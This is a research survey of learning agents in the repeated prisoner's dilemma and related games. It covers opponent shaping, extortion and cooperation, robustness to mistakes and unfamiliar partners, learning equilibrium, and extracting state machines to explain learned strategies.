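Reciprocity helps explain the second step, even though two fixed extorters soon defect on each other. The extorter from before cooperates with probability 0.6 after cooperation and never after defection. Two copies of it therefore have a reciprocity of 0.6, well above the 1/3 threshold, so each gains by cooperating more. If both follow the naive gradient in small steps, without discounting, their forgiveness rises first and they end up cooperating in every round, with a forgiveness of 0.4. Extorters thus start with enough reciprocity to learn cooperation, while most random starting policies do not. On this reading, naive partners matter in training because they give an agent a reason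 to become reciprocal.

The account also explains when and why LOLA works. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's current policy. If it simulates only a few updates, or look-ahead steps, the simulated learner stays close to the real partner, and each agent in effect trains against a naive learner and an extorter at once. If it simulates many, the simulated learner drifts away from the real partner and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated with few look-ahead steps and earned little with many. To check that the agents with many steps were extorting rather than defecting, they froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The naive learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms. Adding back some of the ordinary gradient against the real partner improved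 the returns of agents with many look-ahead steps.

More foresight can therefore make cooperation less likely. COLA's failure to find tit-for-tat may have the same cause, but nobody has shown this.

### Partners that adapt within a single game

All these methods need a partner that updates its parameters while the shaping agent observes it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by using partners that adapt during play. Its agents are recurrent networks that take the whole history of a 100-round game as input. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one policy with five random cooperation probabilities. The agent's input did not identify which kind of partner it had.

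Weis and colleagues tried a standard actor–critic method and a second method called Predictive Policy Improvement. The second method trains a network to predict a game's moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts the agent's play towards actions that do well in the simulation. Both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents over 10 seeds.

They then made two changes to the training, and each led to mutual defection. In one, the agents played only against other learners. In the other, the varied partners stayed but each agent got information about its partner at the start: the five probabilities if the partner was a memory-one policy, or a marker if it was a learner. An agent with this information doesn't have to work out how its partner responds, so it can use one policy for learners and others for everyone else. Its games against learners are then no different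 from ordinary self-play. (With Predictive Policy Improvement, removing the varied partners also meant replacing the games used for initial training with random play, so that comparison changes two things at once.)

Weis and colleagues traced the mechanism in three stages. They first trained an agent only against random memory-one partners, and it learned to identify a new partner within a game and play the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. The frozen agent's parameters never changed, but it still adjusted to its partner during each game, and the extorter exploited that adjustment as earlier shapers exploit a naive learner's updates. Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other. Both became more cooperative during each game, and training then reinforced the change.

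The last stage was less reliable with the actor–critic method. The extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds the pairs later collapsed into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attributed this to unstable training. Their actor–critic extorters had also found an irregular strategy that earned about 1.25 against the frozen agent, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation. They therefore had more to lose by becoming cooperative than the other extorters, which earned about 0.9.

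The games also always ended after 100 rounds, so an agent that could count that far would have no reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues say their small networks behave as they would in an endless game. If so, the cooperation depends partly on the networks' inability to count the rounds, and a more capable network might not cooperate.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, Predictive Policy Improvement has a point where no small change to any agent's network would improve that network's predictions. The proof does not establish whether the agents cooperate at that point.

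### A learned rule that exploits one partner and cooperates with another

In all of these methods, people designed the update rule. Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network, called DUOS, to produce it. After each match of 20 rounds, DUOS uses a record of the match to change the agent's log-odds of cooperating in the opening round and in each of the four states. The record includes the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves, but not the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximize the agent's payoff over a "lifetime" of 100 matches, with 40% of the training weight on copies of DUOS as partners, 40% on naive learners, and the rest on agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. They then added six rounds of training against agents built to exploit DUOS.

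DUOS played 50 matches against a naive learner, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both cooperated about half the time at first. In the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, which gave DUOS 4.39 points a round.

This exploitation depends on how DUOS changes its policy along the way, although it resembles extortion by a fixed strategy. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's final policy and replayed the same lifetimes with it in place from the first match, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and the frozen policy earned 1.37. Someone who examined only the final policy therefore could not tell how its partner became so cooperative.

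One explanation that fits the results is that DUOS rewards cooperation early on and later withdraws the reward. COALA-PG agents treat naive learners similarly, defecting little in the early episodes and exploiting their partner towards the end. The partner may be slow to react because Lee and colleagues' naive learner adjusts its log-odds of cooperating, so a given incentive changes its cooperation probability about 15 times less at 0.93 than at 0.5. The naive learner averaged 0.90 a round over its lifetime, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. The victim of a Press–Dyson extorter does better than the naive learner did.

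When DUOS played a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 93.4% of all rounds and in 99.8% of rounds towards the end. Results were similar when the two players came from separate training runs. Since DUOS isn't told who its partner is, it must be responding to differences in how partners play.

This cooperation is weaker evidence about selfish learners than it seems, because when copies trained against each other, Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of their two returns. The copies therefore had the same interests, as in the shared-reward training described at the start. Against naive learners, DUOS was trained only on its own return, so this problem doesn't affect the evidence that it exploits them.

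In the Coin Game, DUOS didn't learn to shape other agents. Its network could only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step there, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged.

### Shapers against shapers

Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament, which lets us compare how the methods do against themselves. They rescaled each game's self-play scores so that the worst entrant got 0 and the best got 1. SHAPER is similar to COALA-PG but searches for a good network by random variation and selection instead of following gradients.

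| Entrant | Partners in training | Repeated dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Naive learners, copies and others | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| SHAPER | Naive learners only | 0.327 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| M-FOS | Naive learners only | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.970 |
| LOLA, with a fitted model of the partner | None before the match | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.554 |
| POLA, with a fitted model of the partner | None before the match | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.782 |
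| Naive learner | None before the match | 0.031 | 0.848 | 0.101 |

In the repeated dilemma, M-FOS did slightly worse with a copy of itself than naive learners did with each other. It earned 3.88 a round against a naive learner, but M-FOS and SHAPER earned only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Both M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to go straight, which works well if the other driver learns to swerve. When they met, they mostly crashed, earning 0.06 and 0.26 a round. If both had swerved, each would have earned 3.

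In the stag hunt, the same two methods were the best at cooperating with themselves. The best reply to a cooperator in this game is to cooperate, so an agent that learns to maximize its own reward with a naive partner also learns to cooperate.

Lee and colleagues also tested a version of M-FOS that trains first with naive partners, then gradually switches to another M-FOS learner. Pairs trained this way earned 2.99 out of 3 in the repeated dilemma. M-FOS therefore failed in the tournament because of the partners it trained with, as the account by Meulemans and colleagues would predict.

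DUOS had the highest average score in the repeated dilemma, but it earned less than its partner in six of eight pairings. It averaged 2.93 with copies of itself, 2.58 with LOLA, 1.73 with M-FOS and 1.28 with POLA. Its cooperation depends heavily on its partner, even among partners that also try to shape its learning.

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether each competing method reproduced its own published results. M-FOS and LOLA did in the repeated dilemma. Several others had problems:

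- Advantage Alignment, which shapes through estimates of the partner's action values, failed on all six seeds, so they left it out.
- LOQA, which works in a similar way, succeeded on one of three seeds with its published settings and none of three with its released code. They left it out too.
- SHAPER fell slightly short in the repeated dilemma, with 2.97 against a required 3.15, but stayed in the tournament.
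- Reciprocator, which rewards an agent for repaying its partner's influence, failed on all eight seeds with the formula in its paper and passed on all eight with its released code. They used the code.
- Their reconstruction of COALA-PG learned to extort naive learners but failed to reproduce training in a mixed group.

The last of these matters most, because the mixed group is where COALA-PG agents learn to cooperate. COALA-PG has no released code, so the fault may lie in the reconstruction. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation from a mixed pool with a different method, but their team overlaps with that of Meulemans and colleagues, so the result isn't an independent check. The tournament table isn't independent either, since Lee and colleagues designed both DUOS and the contest, and any bias would favor DUOS. Fifty matches may also be too few for methods that start from scratch, such as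 LOLA and POLA.

### Which kind of stability, and at what price in information

The methods differ in what information they require about the partner and in which of the four kinds of stability they might provide.

| Method | What it needs while playing | Evidence of stability | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | The partner's policy or a model of it, its payoffs and an assumed learning rule | Pairs reach tit-for-tat, an equilibrium when γ is high enough | It can leave stable fixed points, and long look-ahead brings back extortion |
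| Stable Opponent Shaping | The same | Proven convergence to stable fixed points | The proof doesn't favour cooperation |
| COLA | The partner's policy, payoffs and gradients | It converges at more learning rates than LOLA | It can leave stable fixed points and doesn't learn tit-for-tat |
| POLA | The same as LOLA | Its steps don't depend on how the program stores the policy | A version with a fitted partner model did badly against itself over 50 matches |
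| M-FOS | The partner's policy, in matrix games | Pairs that trained together cooperate almost fully | Copies trained only on naive learners don't |
| COALA-PG | Its own history over many episodes | Always defecting is not an equilibrium in a mixed group | Cooperation disappears without naive learners |
| Weis and colleagues' agents | The history of the current game | Cooperation over 10 seeds | Some pairs of actor–critic extorters fell back into defection |
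| DUOS | Its own payoffs and both players' moves | Copies from separate training runs cooperate | Cooperation is much weaker with most other methods |

Only Stable Opponent Shaping comes with a proof that learning settles at stable points. For the other methods, the main evidence that cooperation lasts is that the agents were still cooperating when training ended. This is weak evidence, because Goll and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated for two million rounds and then stopped cooperating. The equilibrium claims are better supported for LOLA than for recurrent networks, because tit-for-tat is simple enough to check by hand, while nobody has examined how the networks respond to most histories.

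The newer methods need less information during play but more control over training. DUOS never sees its partner's policy in a match, but Lee and colleagues used both players' exact policies to compute the returns it trained on. Weis and colleagues' agents need no model of their partner, but they must train with varied partners and without labels telling them apart. A developer who trains an agent alone can arrange this. Nobody controls the mix of partners if the agent's eventual partners come from other developers, who may have trained them only to exploit naive learners. The encounters between M-FOS and SHAPER suggest how such meetings can go.

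## Does cooperation learned in self-play survive mistakes and unfamiliar partners?

An agent that has seen only cooperation in self-play has had little chance to learn how to respond to a defection. A single mistake can produce a defection, and a partner from another training run may also defect.

### One accidental defection

Suppose two Pavlov players have cooperated for many rounds and one defects once by mistake. The player that slipped gets 4 in that round and the other gets 0. Because their moves differed, both defect in the next round and get 1 each. Their moves now match, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the slip. In total, the player that slipped scores 1 point less than it would have without the mistake, and its partner scores 5 points less.

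Two tit-for-tat players do worse because they take turns defecting after the slip, so each averages 2. Two grim-trigger players both defect from the next round on and get 1 each. The table shows the row player's long-run average after a single slip by either player.

| | With Pavlov | With tit-for-tat | With grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pavlov** | 3 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1.67 | 2 | 1 |
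| **Grim trigger** | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

The most lopsided pair is Pavlov with grim trigger, because grim trigger now always defects and Pavlov still cooperates with it every second round.

Before the slip, all nine pairings score 3 a round, so perfect self-play scores don't reflect these differences. The differences remain if mistakes keep happening. When every move has a 5% chance of flipping, two Pavlov players average 2.73 a round, two tit-for-tat players 2, and two grim-trigger players about 1.1. Tit-for-tat's long-run average is 2 however rare the mistakes are, because a second slip is as likely to turn the alternation into mutual defection as into mutual cooperation. Two unconditional cooperators would average 2.9, but any partner could exploit them.

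### Measuring the two weaknesses

The cross-play gap is the difference between agents' average score with the partners they trained with and their average score with partners from other runs. Suppose three training runs ended in Pavlov, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. If no agent makes a mistake, the gap is zero. After one mistake, the average score is 2 with training partners and 1.39 with partners from other runs, a gap of 0.61. Cross-play tests can therefore also fail to reveal the problem unless the experimenters force some mistakes.

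Exploitability is how much a partner could gain by departing from the behaviour an agent expects. If the agent plays π₁ and expects π₂, it is

max V₂(π₁, π₂′) − V₂(π₁, π₂)

where the maximum runs over all policies π₂′ the partner could use. Against an unconditional cooperator, the partner gains 1 a round by defecting. Against Pavlov, a patient partner gains nothing. But a partner that defects anyway still holds Pavlov to 0.5, so the agent's own loss needs measuring as well.

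The usual test is to freeze the agent and train a new learner against it. The learner's gain is only a lower bound on how much the agent can be exploited, since the learner may not find the best attack.

### Different ideas of a fair split

Separate training runs can reach incompatible conventions even if every agent benefits from cooperating. In the simplest case, two agents each choose B or S, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The agents in each run settle on B or S by chance and then score 1 in every round. When agents from different runs are paired, only half of the pairs match on average, and a pair that doesn't match at first never will if both agents have stopped learning.

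Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examined a harder case, in which the players also prefer different conventions. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, each gets 0. Three reasonable standards of fairness recommend three different solutions. Both choosing B gives the highest total payoff, 5. Both choosing S is best for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Using a coin flip that both players can see to decide between B and S gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers separately train their agents to follow different standards like these. In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, all three standards recommend mutual cooperation.

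Stastny and colleagues tested two methods, LOLA and a version of an algorithm by Lerer and Peysakhovich. That algorithm learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to punishing when it detects a defection. In the version tested, the designer chooses the standard of fairness that the cooperative policy maximises. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the B-or-S game and an asymmetric Coin Game, scores fell slightly between runs that used the same standard, and sharply between runs that used different ones. The scoring was lenient, since a pair got full marks for doing best by any of the standards in the experiment. The temptation to defect cannot explain the failure in the B-or-S game, because no player there gains by failing to match.

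In the asymmetric Coin Game, some agents also mistook a different standard of fairness for defection and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave their agents a set of acceptable standards. If the partner seemed to be following another standard in the set, the agent picked its own standard again at random. It punished only behavior that fit no standard in the set. In the B-or-S game, coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

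The drawback of accepting either standard is that a flexible agent ends up following the one its partner insists on. In the B-or-S game, a stubborn first player gets 4 with a flexible partner, compared with an average of about 3 if both are flexible, and a stubborn second player gets 2 instead of 1.5. If both are stubborn, each gets 0. Developers deciding how flexible to make their agents are therefore playing Chicken with each other. Stastny and colleagues also assumed that each agent knows the other's rewards. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it harder to tell whether its partner was following a different standard or defecting.

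### When the learning algorithm is the strategy

An agent may keep learning after its developer deploys it, so a good policy today does not guarantee good behavior later. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, therefore treat each developer's choice of learning algorithm as its strategy. The algorithms play each other, and each developer's payoff is its algorithm's long-run average reward. Two algorithms are in learning equilibrium, a concept Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2003, if neither developer could do better by submitting a different one.

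This test is stricter than checking where learning ends. Two naive learners that settle into mutual defection are in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated dilemma but not a learning equilibrium, because either developer could submit the fixed extortioner from earlier instead and raise its average payoff from 1 to 3.4 once the other agent had learned to give in.

Clifton and Riché propose a method called learning tit-for-tat. The developers agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of the rewards, and each agent learns to maximise it. If an agent detects that its partner isn't doing the same, it punishes the partner for a limited time.

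Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a working draft from June 2020, first consider agents that can verify each other's algorithm. The agent spends each block of play learning and playing the cooperative policy if its partner followed the cooperative algorithm throughout the previous block, or a punishment policy if the partner defected. Permanent punishment would also work in theory, but they chose a more forgiving rule. They present a proof that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium under several assumptions, including one they call unrealistic, that no early action can permanently change what happens later.

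The proof also appears to have a gap. It assumes that a deviating player earns no more than the cooperative payoff while its partner is still cooperating, but a player that defects during such a block earns more. Suppose the blocks are about equally long and a player alternates between defecting for one block and being punished for the next. With the payoffs used here, it averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, so the punishment still deters defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it averages 3, the same as it would get from cooperating. Pavlov's one-round punishment has the same limit. A longer punishment would fix the problem, but each false alarm would then reduce payoffs by more.

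### Detecting defection from noisy evidence

Agents can usually see each other's actions but not each other's algorithms. In Clifton and Riché's experiments, the agent fits two models to its partner's recent actions. The first assumes the partner is learning to maximise the sum of both rewards, while the second allows any policy. The agent resamples the data many times and checks which model fits each sample better. At a cutoff of q = 0.95, it punishes only if the second model fits better in at least 95% of the samples. At q = 0.55, it punishes on much weaker evidence.

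Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that runs the same test on its own behaviour and defects whenever it predicts that defecting will go unpunished. The table gives average rewards over 4,000 rounds of a game in which each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. In these results, the exploiter assumes a cutoff of 0.95.

| Agent's cutoff q | Two such agents together | Agent against the exploiter | Exploiter |
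|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28 and −1.20 | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13 and −1.10 | −1.21 | −1.35 |
| 0.95 | −1.11 and −1.11 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

The lenient agent does slightly better in self-play than the suspicious one, though standard errors of up to 0.1 leave the size of the difference uncertain. The exploiter takes advantage of the lenient agent, but the suspicious agent makes exploiting it less rewarding. Given more time, every pair in this experiment converged to mutual cooperation, including those with an exploiter. Clifton and Riché let the second developer choose only between learning tit-for-tat and this type of exploiter, so other attacks might succeed. Their agent also lost a lot of reward by punishing a naive selfish learner, which kept defecting.

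The method could mistake cooperative partners for defectors, and Clifton and Riché report that it needed a fair amount of tuning. If the model of a cooperative partner is almost certain about the next action, one unexpected move counts heavily against the partner being cooperative. An action with a predicted probability of 0.001 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, while one with a probability of 0.5 lowers it by only 0.7. In the Coin Game, a cooperative partner that took a different but equally short path to a coin could look like a defector. Clifton and Riché dealt with this by keeping the policies partly random.

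The later experiments also let an agent announce that it is punishing, so its partner doesn't treat the punishment as a new defection. Without such announcements, a false alarm could start the same cycle of retaliation that a mistake can start between two tit-for-tat players.

### Training with and without noise

A developer can include mistakes in training instead of building in a rule for handling them. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, many of them from earlier research. They mostly used an evolutionary search that ran for 500 generations, keeping the best 10 of 40 candidates in each generation and producing variants of them. This is reinforcement learning only in a broad sense, and it isn't self-play, because the opponents don't train alongside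 the candidates.

The tournament had 176 entrants, matches of 200 rounds, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Harper and colleagues ran it 50,000 times without noise and 50,000 times with a 5% chance that each action would flip. Without noise, the eleven highest-scoring strategies had all been trained. The best of them never defected first, but they retaliated quickly and exploited weak opponents. Unconditional defection beat about 162 of its 175 opponents but missed the top 15 by score because it earned little in each match.

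Harper and colleagues trained some designs both with and without noise, so we can see what training with noise changes. The state machine in the table moves between 16 internal states during play.

| Design | Noise in training | Score without noise | Score with noise | Opponents beaten with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 2.912 | 2.410 | 138 |
| Neural network | 5% | 2.864 | 2.534 | 75 |
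| State machine | None | 2.952 | 2.375 | 103 |
| State machine | 5% | 2.919 | 2.515 | 89 |

Training with noise lowered the network's score by 0.048 points a round in clean play and raised it by 0.124 in noisy play. The noise-trained network is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects at least 28% of matches to be noisy. For the state machine, the threshold is 19%. The noise-trained network scored higher than the one trained without noise, although it beat only about half as many opponents. A likely reason is that it accepts a small loss to an opponent to restore cooperation.

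Noise in training doesn't help every design equally. The best strategy without noise was a table of responses to the opening moves and the last two rounds, and it dropped out of the top 15 once there was noise. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds are too few to distinguish a mistake from a probe, an apology or a retaliation. When they trained a deterministic strategy that remembered only the last round, it became grim trigger, which can't recover from a single mistake by either player. The winner with noise, with a score of 2.573, was DBS, a human-designed strategy that analyses its opponent and allows for mistakes, but it didn't win at 1% noise.

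These scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar partners than the number of opponents suggests, because the strategies had trained against many of the same opponents. DBS and several others were exceptions, since they weren't in the collection during most of the training. Harper and colleagues also didn't train anything to exploit the winners. Lee and colleagues' DUOS, which also trained with varied partners, cooperated much less with most other methods than with copies of itself.

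### Cooperating, then punishing

The most recent attempt to combine cooperation with resistance to exploitation uses the same payoffs as the examples here. In reciprocal Q-augmentation, which Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, an agent learns the value Q(a, b) of playing a while its partner plays b. It also learns to predict the partner's reply b̂ to each of its own actions. It then chooses actions by

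Q(a, b) + α Q(b̂, a)

The second term is the agent's own estimate of what it would receive in its partner's position, and α is the weight on that estimate. With single-round payoffs and α = 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6, and defecting against one is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4, and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, as it would for any α above 1/3.

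Agents of this kind cooperated reliably with copies of themselves. The method doesn't need access to the partner's rewards, but in a symmetric game the partner's payoffs are the agent's own with the seats exchanged. Its success in self-play is thus close to the success of training on shared rewards. (Morri and colleagues also got cooperation when the two players' payoffs differed in size but kept the same order.)

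Such an agent is easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues paired it with a selfish learner trained by PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. By the end of training, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 a round, while the PPO learner earned 3.7.

They then gave the agent a second policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it, and a rule for switching. The agent keeps a running total of how much less it gets from the partner's actions than it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the second policy for K rounds, resets the total to zero and cooperates again. With this rule, the agent and the PPO learner together scored 5.99 out of a possible 6 per round. Only mutual cooperation gives a score of 6, so they must have cooperated in nearly every round. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand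 or learned both policies while playing. Two PPO learners together scored 2 per round.

The rule helped less in the river-cleaning grid world that Meulemans and colleagues used. Total reward was 16 with switching, 18 with the purely cooperative agent and 14 for two PPO learners, but standard deviations were as high as 5, so these figures don't establish a ranking. The only exploiters in the study were PPO learners, and none was trained specifically to stay just below the threshold.

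Morri and colleagues don't report tests with accidental defections or matches between two switching agents, and the rule could go wrong in both cases. The running total hardly falls while the partner cooperates, so accidental defections add up over a long game. For the second case, suppose an agent plays a copy of itself, the third defection triggers punishment, and K = 10. Once one agent starts punishing, the copy counts three defections and starts punishing too. When the first agent returns to cooperation, the copy still has three rounds of punishment left, and those defections trigger the first agent's punishment again. The two repeat this indefinitely and average about 1.46 a round.

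A shorter punishment avoids this cycle. At K = 2, the copy sees only two defections, too few on their own to trigger punishment. With these payoffs, two rounds of punishment also deter a deliberate exploiter, because it gains 3 points from three defections and loses 4 from the punishment.

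## Why is a learned strategy hard to explain?

People wrote the punishment rule that Morri and colleagues' agents follow, and it fits in a sentence, so we could work out that two of these agents might punish each other forever. A self-play agent learns its rule during training. To explain the agent, we have to recover that rule from its play or its parameters, and both can mislead.

### What self-play doesn't record

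Of the 16 deterministic memory-one policies, eight cooperate after mutual cooperation. Once two copies of any one of these eight cooperate in the same round, they keep cooperating, so the record of play from then on is the same for all eight.

The eight policies behave very differently, though, if the co-player switches to defecting in every round. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger earn 1 a round. Pavlov and one other policy earn 0.5, because they go back to cooperating every second round. The other four never retaliate and earn nothing.

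The parameters of a policy this simple show how it would reply even in situations that play doesn't reach. But some of those replies may be accidental, because training stops adjusting a reply once play no longer reaches the situation that calls for it. The identical naive learners in an earlier example started near tit-for-tat, with a forgiveness of 0.1, and ended up cooperating in every round with a forgiveness of 0.14. If their forgiveness starts at 0.5, they also end up cooperating in every round, but with a forgiveness of 0.51.

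The second pair would leave about half of all defections unpunished, and the first pair about one in seven. The second pair's leniency is mostly left over from the starting policy, which learning had barely changed by the time both agents stopped defecting. It could easily be misread as a way of recovering from mistakes.

### More situations than anyone can test

A policy that remembers n rounds needs a response to each of 4ⁿ possible histories. Ignoring the opening moves, there are 2 to the power 4ⁿ deterministic policies: 16 for one round of memory, 65,536 for two, and about 18 billion billion for three.

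The task is easier than these figures make it look, because each observed reply rules out half of the remaining policies. Sixteen replies are enough to identify a two-round policy and 64 to identify a three-round one, although a ten-round policy takes more than a million. The bigger problem is that the tester usually doesn't know how many past rounds the policy uses. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, a strategy called Spiteful Tit For Tat played tit-for-tat until its opponent defected twice in a row, and then defected forever. Someone who tried only single defections would take it for ordinary tit-for-tat. Another entrant, Fool Me Once, ignored the first defection and defected forever after the second, so someone who tested it with only one defection would take it for an unconditional cooperator.

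A neural network can be as easy to describe as a table. In the repeated dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues trained a two-layer network that had only five possible inputs, one for the opening round and one for each outcome of the previous round. Five probabilities describe it completely, however many weights it has. Harper and colleagues' best networks had only five hidden nodes, but they took 17 inputs, including the round number and running totals of both players' cooperations and defections. Their reply to a defection can therefore change during a match, and no short table covers all the cases.

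### The partner is part of the explanation

Even a complete description of an agent's policy may not explain how the agent came to learn it. A naive learner learns to always cooperate with both tit-for-tat and an extortioner that reciprocates only 40% of its cooperation. It scores 3 points a round with tit-for-tat and 1.2 with the extortioner. Its final policy is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether its partner was exploiting it.

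If an agent is still learning, its current policy may also not explain why its partner behaves as it does. When Lee and colleagues froze a copy of DUOS, for instance, it no longer got naive learners to cooperate, because the exploitation had depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time.

### Forcing chosen situations

The most direct remedy is to bring about a situation and record how the agent replies. For the eight policies above, the tester first makes the co-player defect after mutual cooperation. If the agent retaliates, the co-player's next move leads to one of the two remaining situations. If the agent doesn't retaliate, no move by the co-player can lead to either one, so the tester has to override one of the agent's own moves. When a policy chooses at random, the tester needs about 400 replies to estimate a cooperation probability to within five percentage points.

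Aghajohari and colleagues automated part of this search, but to train an agent rather than explain one. Their agent plays a six-round dilemma against a "detective", which considers every sequence of moves it could make, samples the agent's replies to each, and picks the one that gives it the highest reward. This reaches situations that two cooperating copies of the agent would never produce. The detective has 64 possible sequences of moves in six rounds, but would have more than a million in 20.

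Forcing a situation in a social dilemma can reveal an agent's hidden reply, and economists test pricing programs the same way, by forcing one to cut its price. The agent really would reply that way, but the test doesn't show whether the reply was produced by training or is a leftover. The test also covers only the history that the tester chose. Harper and colleagues found that lookup tables did better if they considered the opponent's opening moves, so a defection in the first round may have consequences that one in the hundredth round doesn't. As a follow-up, they suggest forcing every strategy to defect in the first round.

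### Extracting a state machine

A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states and a rule for moving between them. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov each need only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. All three switch from cooperating to defecting when the co-player defects. Tit-for-tat switches back when the co-player cooperates, Pavlov switches back when the co-player defects, and grim trigger never switches back. A recurrent network's strategy would be easy to read if somebody could turn the network into a machine like this.

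In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert a recurrent network into a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of memory states. Because a recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers that can take any value, they train a second network to re-encode that list in units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. They train another to do the same for the agent's observations, and insert both into the original network. They then run the modified network, record every step from one memory state to the next, and merge states to get the smallest machine that fits. In one family of test tasks with known solutions, this recovered exactly the right machine in 11 of 12 settings.

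However, the machine contains only transitions that occurred during the runs. If the runs consist of unbroken cooperation, tit-for-tat, Pavlov and grim trigger all yield the same machine, with a single state that leads back to itself. Koul and colleagues made 30% of the moves random in part of each Atari run to cover more situations, but rare situations still caused failures. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The extracted machine didn't press it, and its best score was 423, compared with 773 for the original network. A defection after a hundred rounds of cooperation is just as rare, and the agent's reply to it may be the most important part of the strategy.

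*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, criticizes the merging step. Merging can put game positions that a person would see as unrelated into one state, which makes the state hard to interpret. It can also make a strategy look more responsive than it is. The unmerged machine for the game Boxing ran through a fixed sequence of 1,274 states, and the screen never affected which came next. The merged machine had 19 states, and in every one the next step depended on the screen. A merged state also keeps the replies of all the states combined in it, so the machine can contain replies to situations that never occurred in the runs.

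Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unmerged machine, shorten sequences in which nothing branches, and examine the decision points that remain. They then remove branches one at a time and check whether the score falls. In all seven Atari games they could remove every branch without any loss, which left a fixed list of moves that ignored the screen. The Pong network, for example, had learned to distinguish odd rounds from even ones by a tiny difference in where the ball started, but the distinction didn't help it win. (The games were deterministic, so a fixed list of moves could work. In a lunar-landing task with random variation, most of the decision points had to stay.)

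This pruning test would be misleading in a dilemma. If two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, removing one player's retaliation leaves its score at 3, so the retaliation would be dismissed as an accident of learning. But a partner that was still learning would soon discover that it could defect without being punished. The test would be useful only if it measured the score against partners that try to exploit the agent.

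Newer extraction methods give better control over the machine's size. The method in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the number of memory states in advance. Hudák and colleagues extract machines because standard software can compute a machine's expected return exactly, but not the network's. In most tasks with a single environment, machines with three memory states did almost as well as the network. In an interception task, for instance, the machine succeeded with probability 0.99 and the network with probability 1.00. When one policy had to handle a family of environments, the machines sometimes fell further behind, and in one such task the gap grew as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the memory take continuous values again, so the small number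 of states had caused it.

A similar score is weak evidence that a machine explains a strategy, because in self-play an unconditional cooperator earns exactly what tit-for-tat earns. In addition, the evidence for extraction in these three studies comes from synthetic tasks, Atari games, and control and planning problems, none of which is a social dilemma.

### Machines trained on the dilemma itself

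A policy that is a state machine from the start can be read directly, without an extraction step. Harper and colleagues trained 16-state machines to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each machine is a table with 32 entries, one for each combination of the current state and the opponent's last move, and each entry gives the machine's next move and next state. The table can be filled in about 10⁴⁸ ways, but the finished table fits on a page, and anyone who has it can work out the machine's reply to any history.

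Training left two of the 16 states unused. No other state leads to them, so no opponent can trigger them, and deleting them wouldn't change any reply. Retaliation also goes unused when two cooperators play each other, but a single defection can trigger it.

The table doesn't show what each state is for, and with 14 states in use that can be hard to work out. Smaller machines are easier to read, and in this tournament they scored almost as well as larger ones. A four-state machine scored 2.910 a round, compared with 2.952 for the 16-state machine. When 5% of moves flipped at random, the four-state machine scored slightly higher, at 2.393 against 2.375, although neither had trained with noise.

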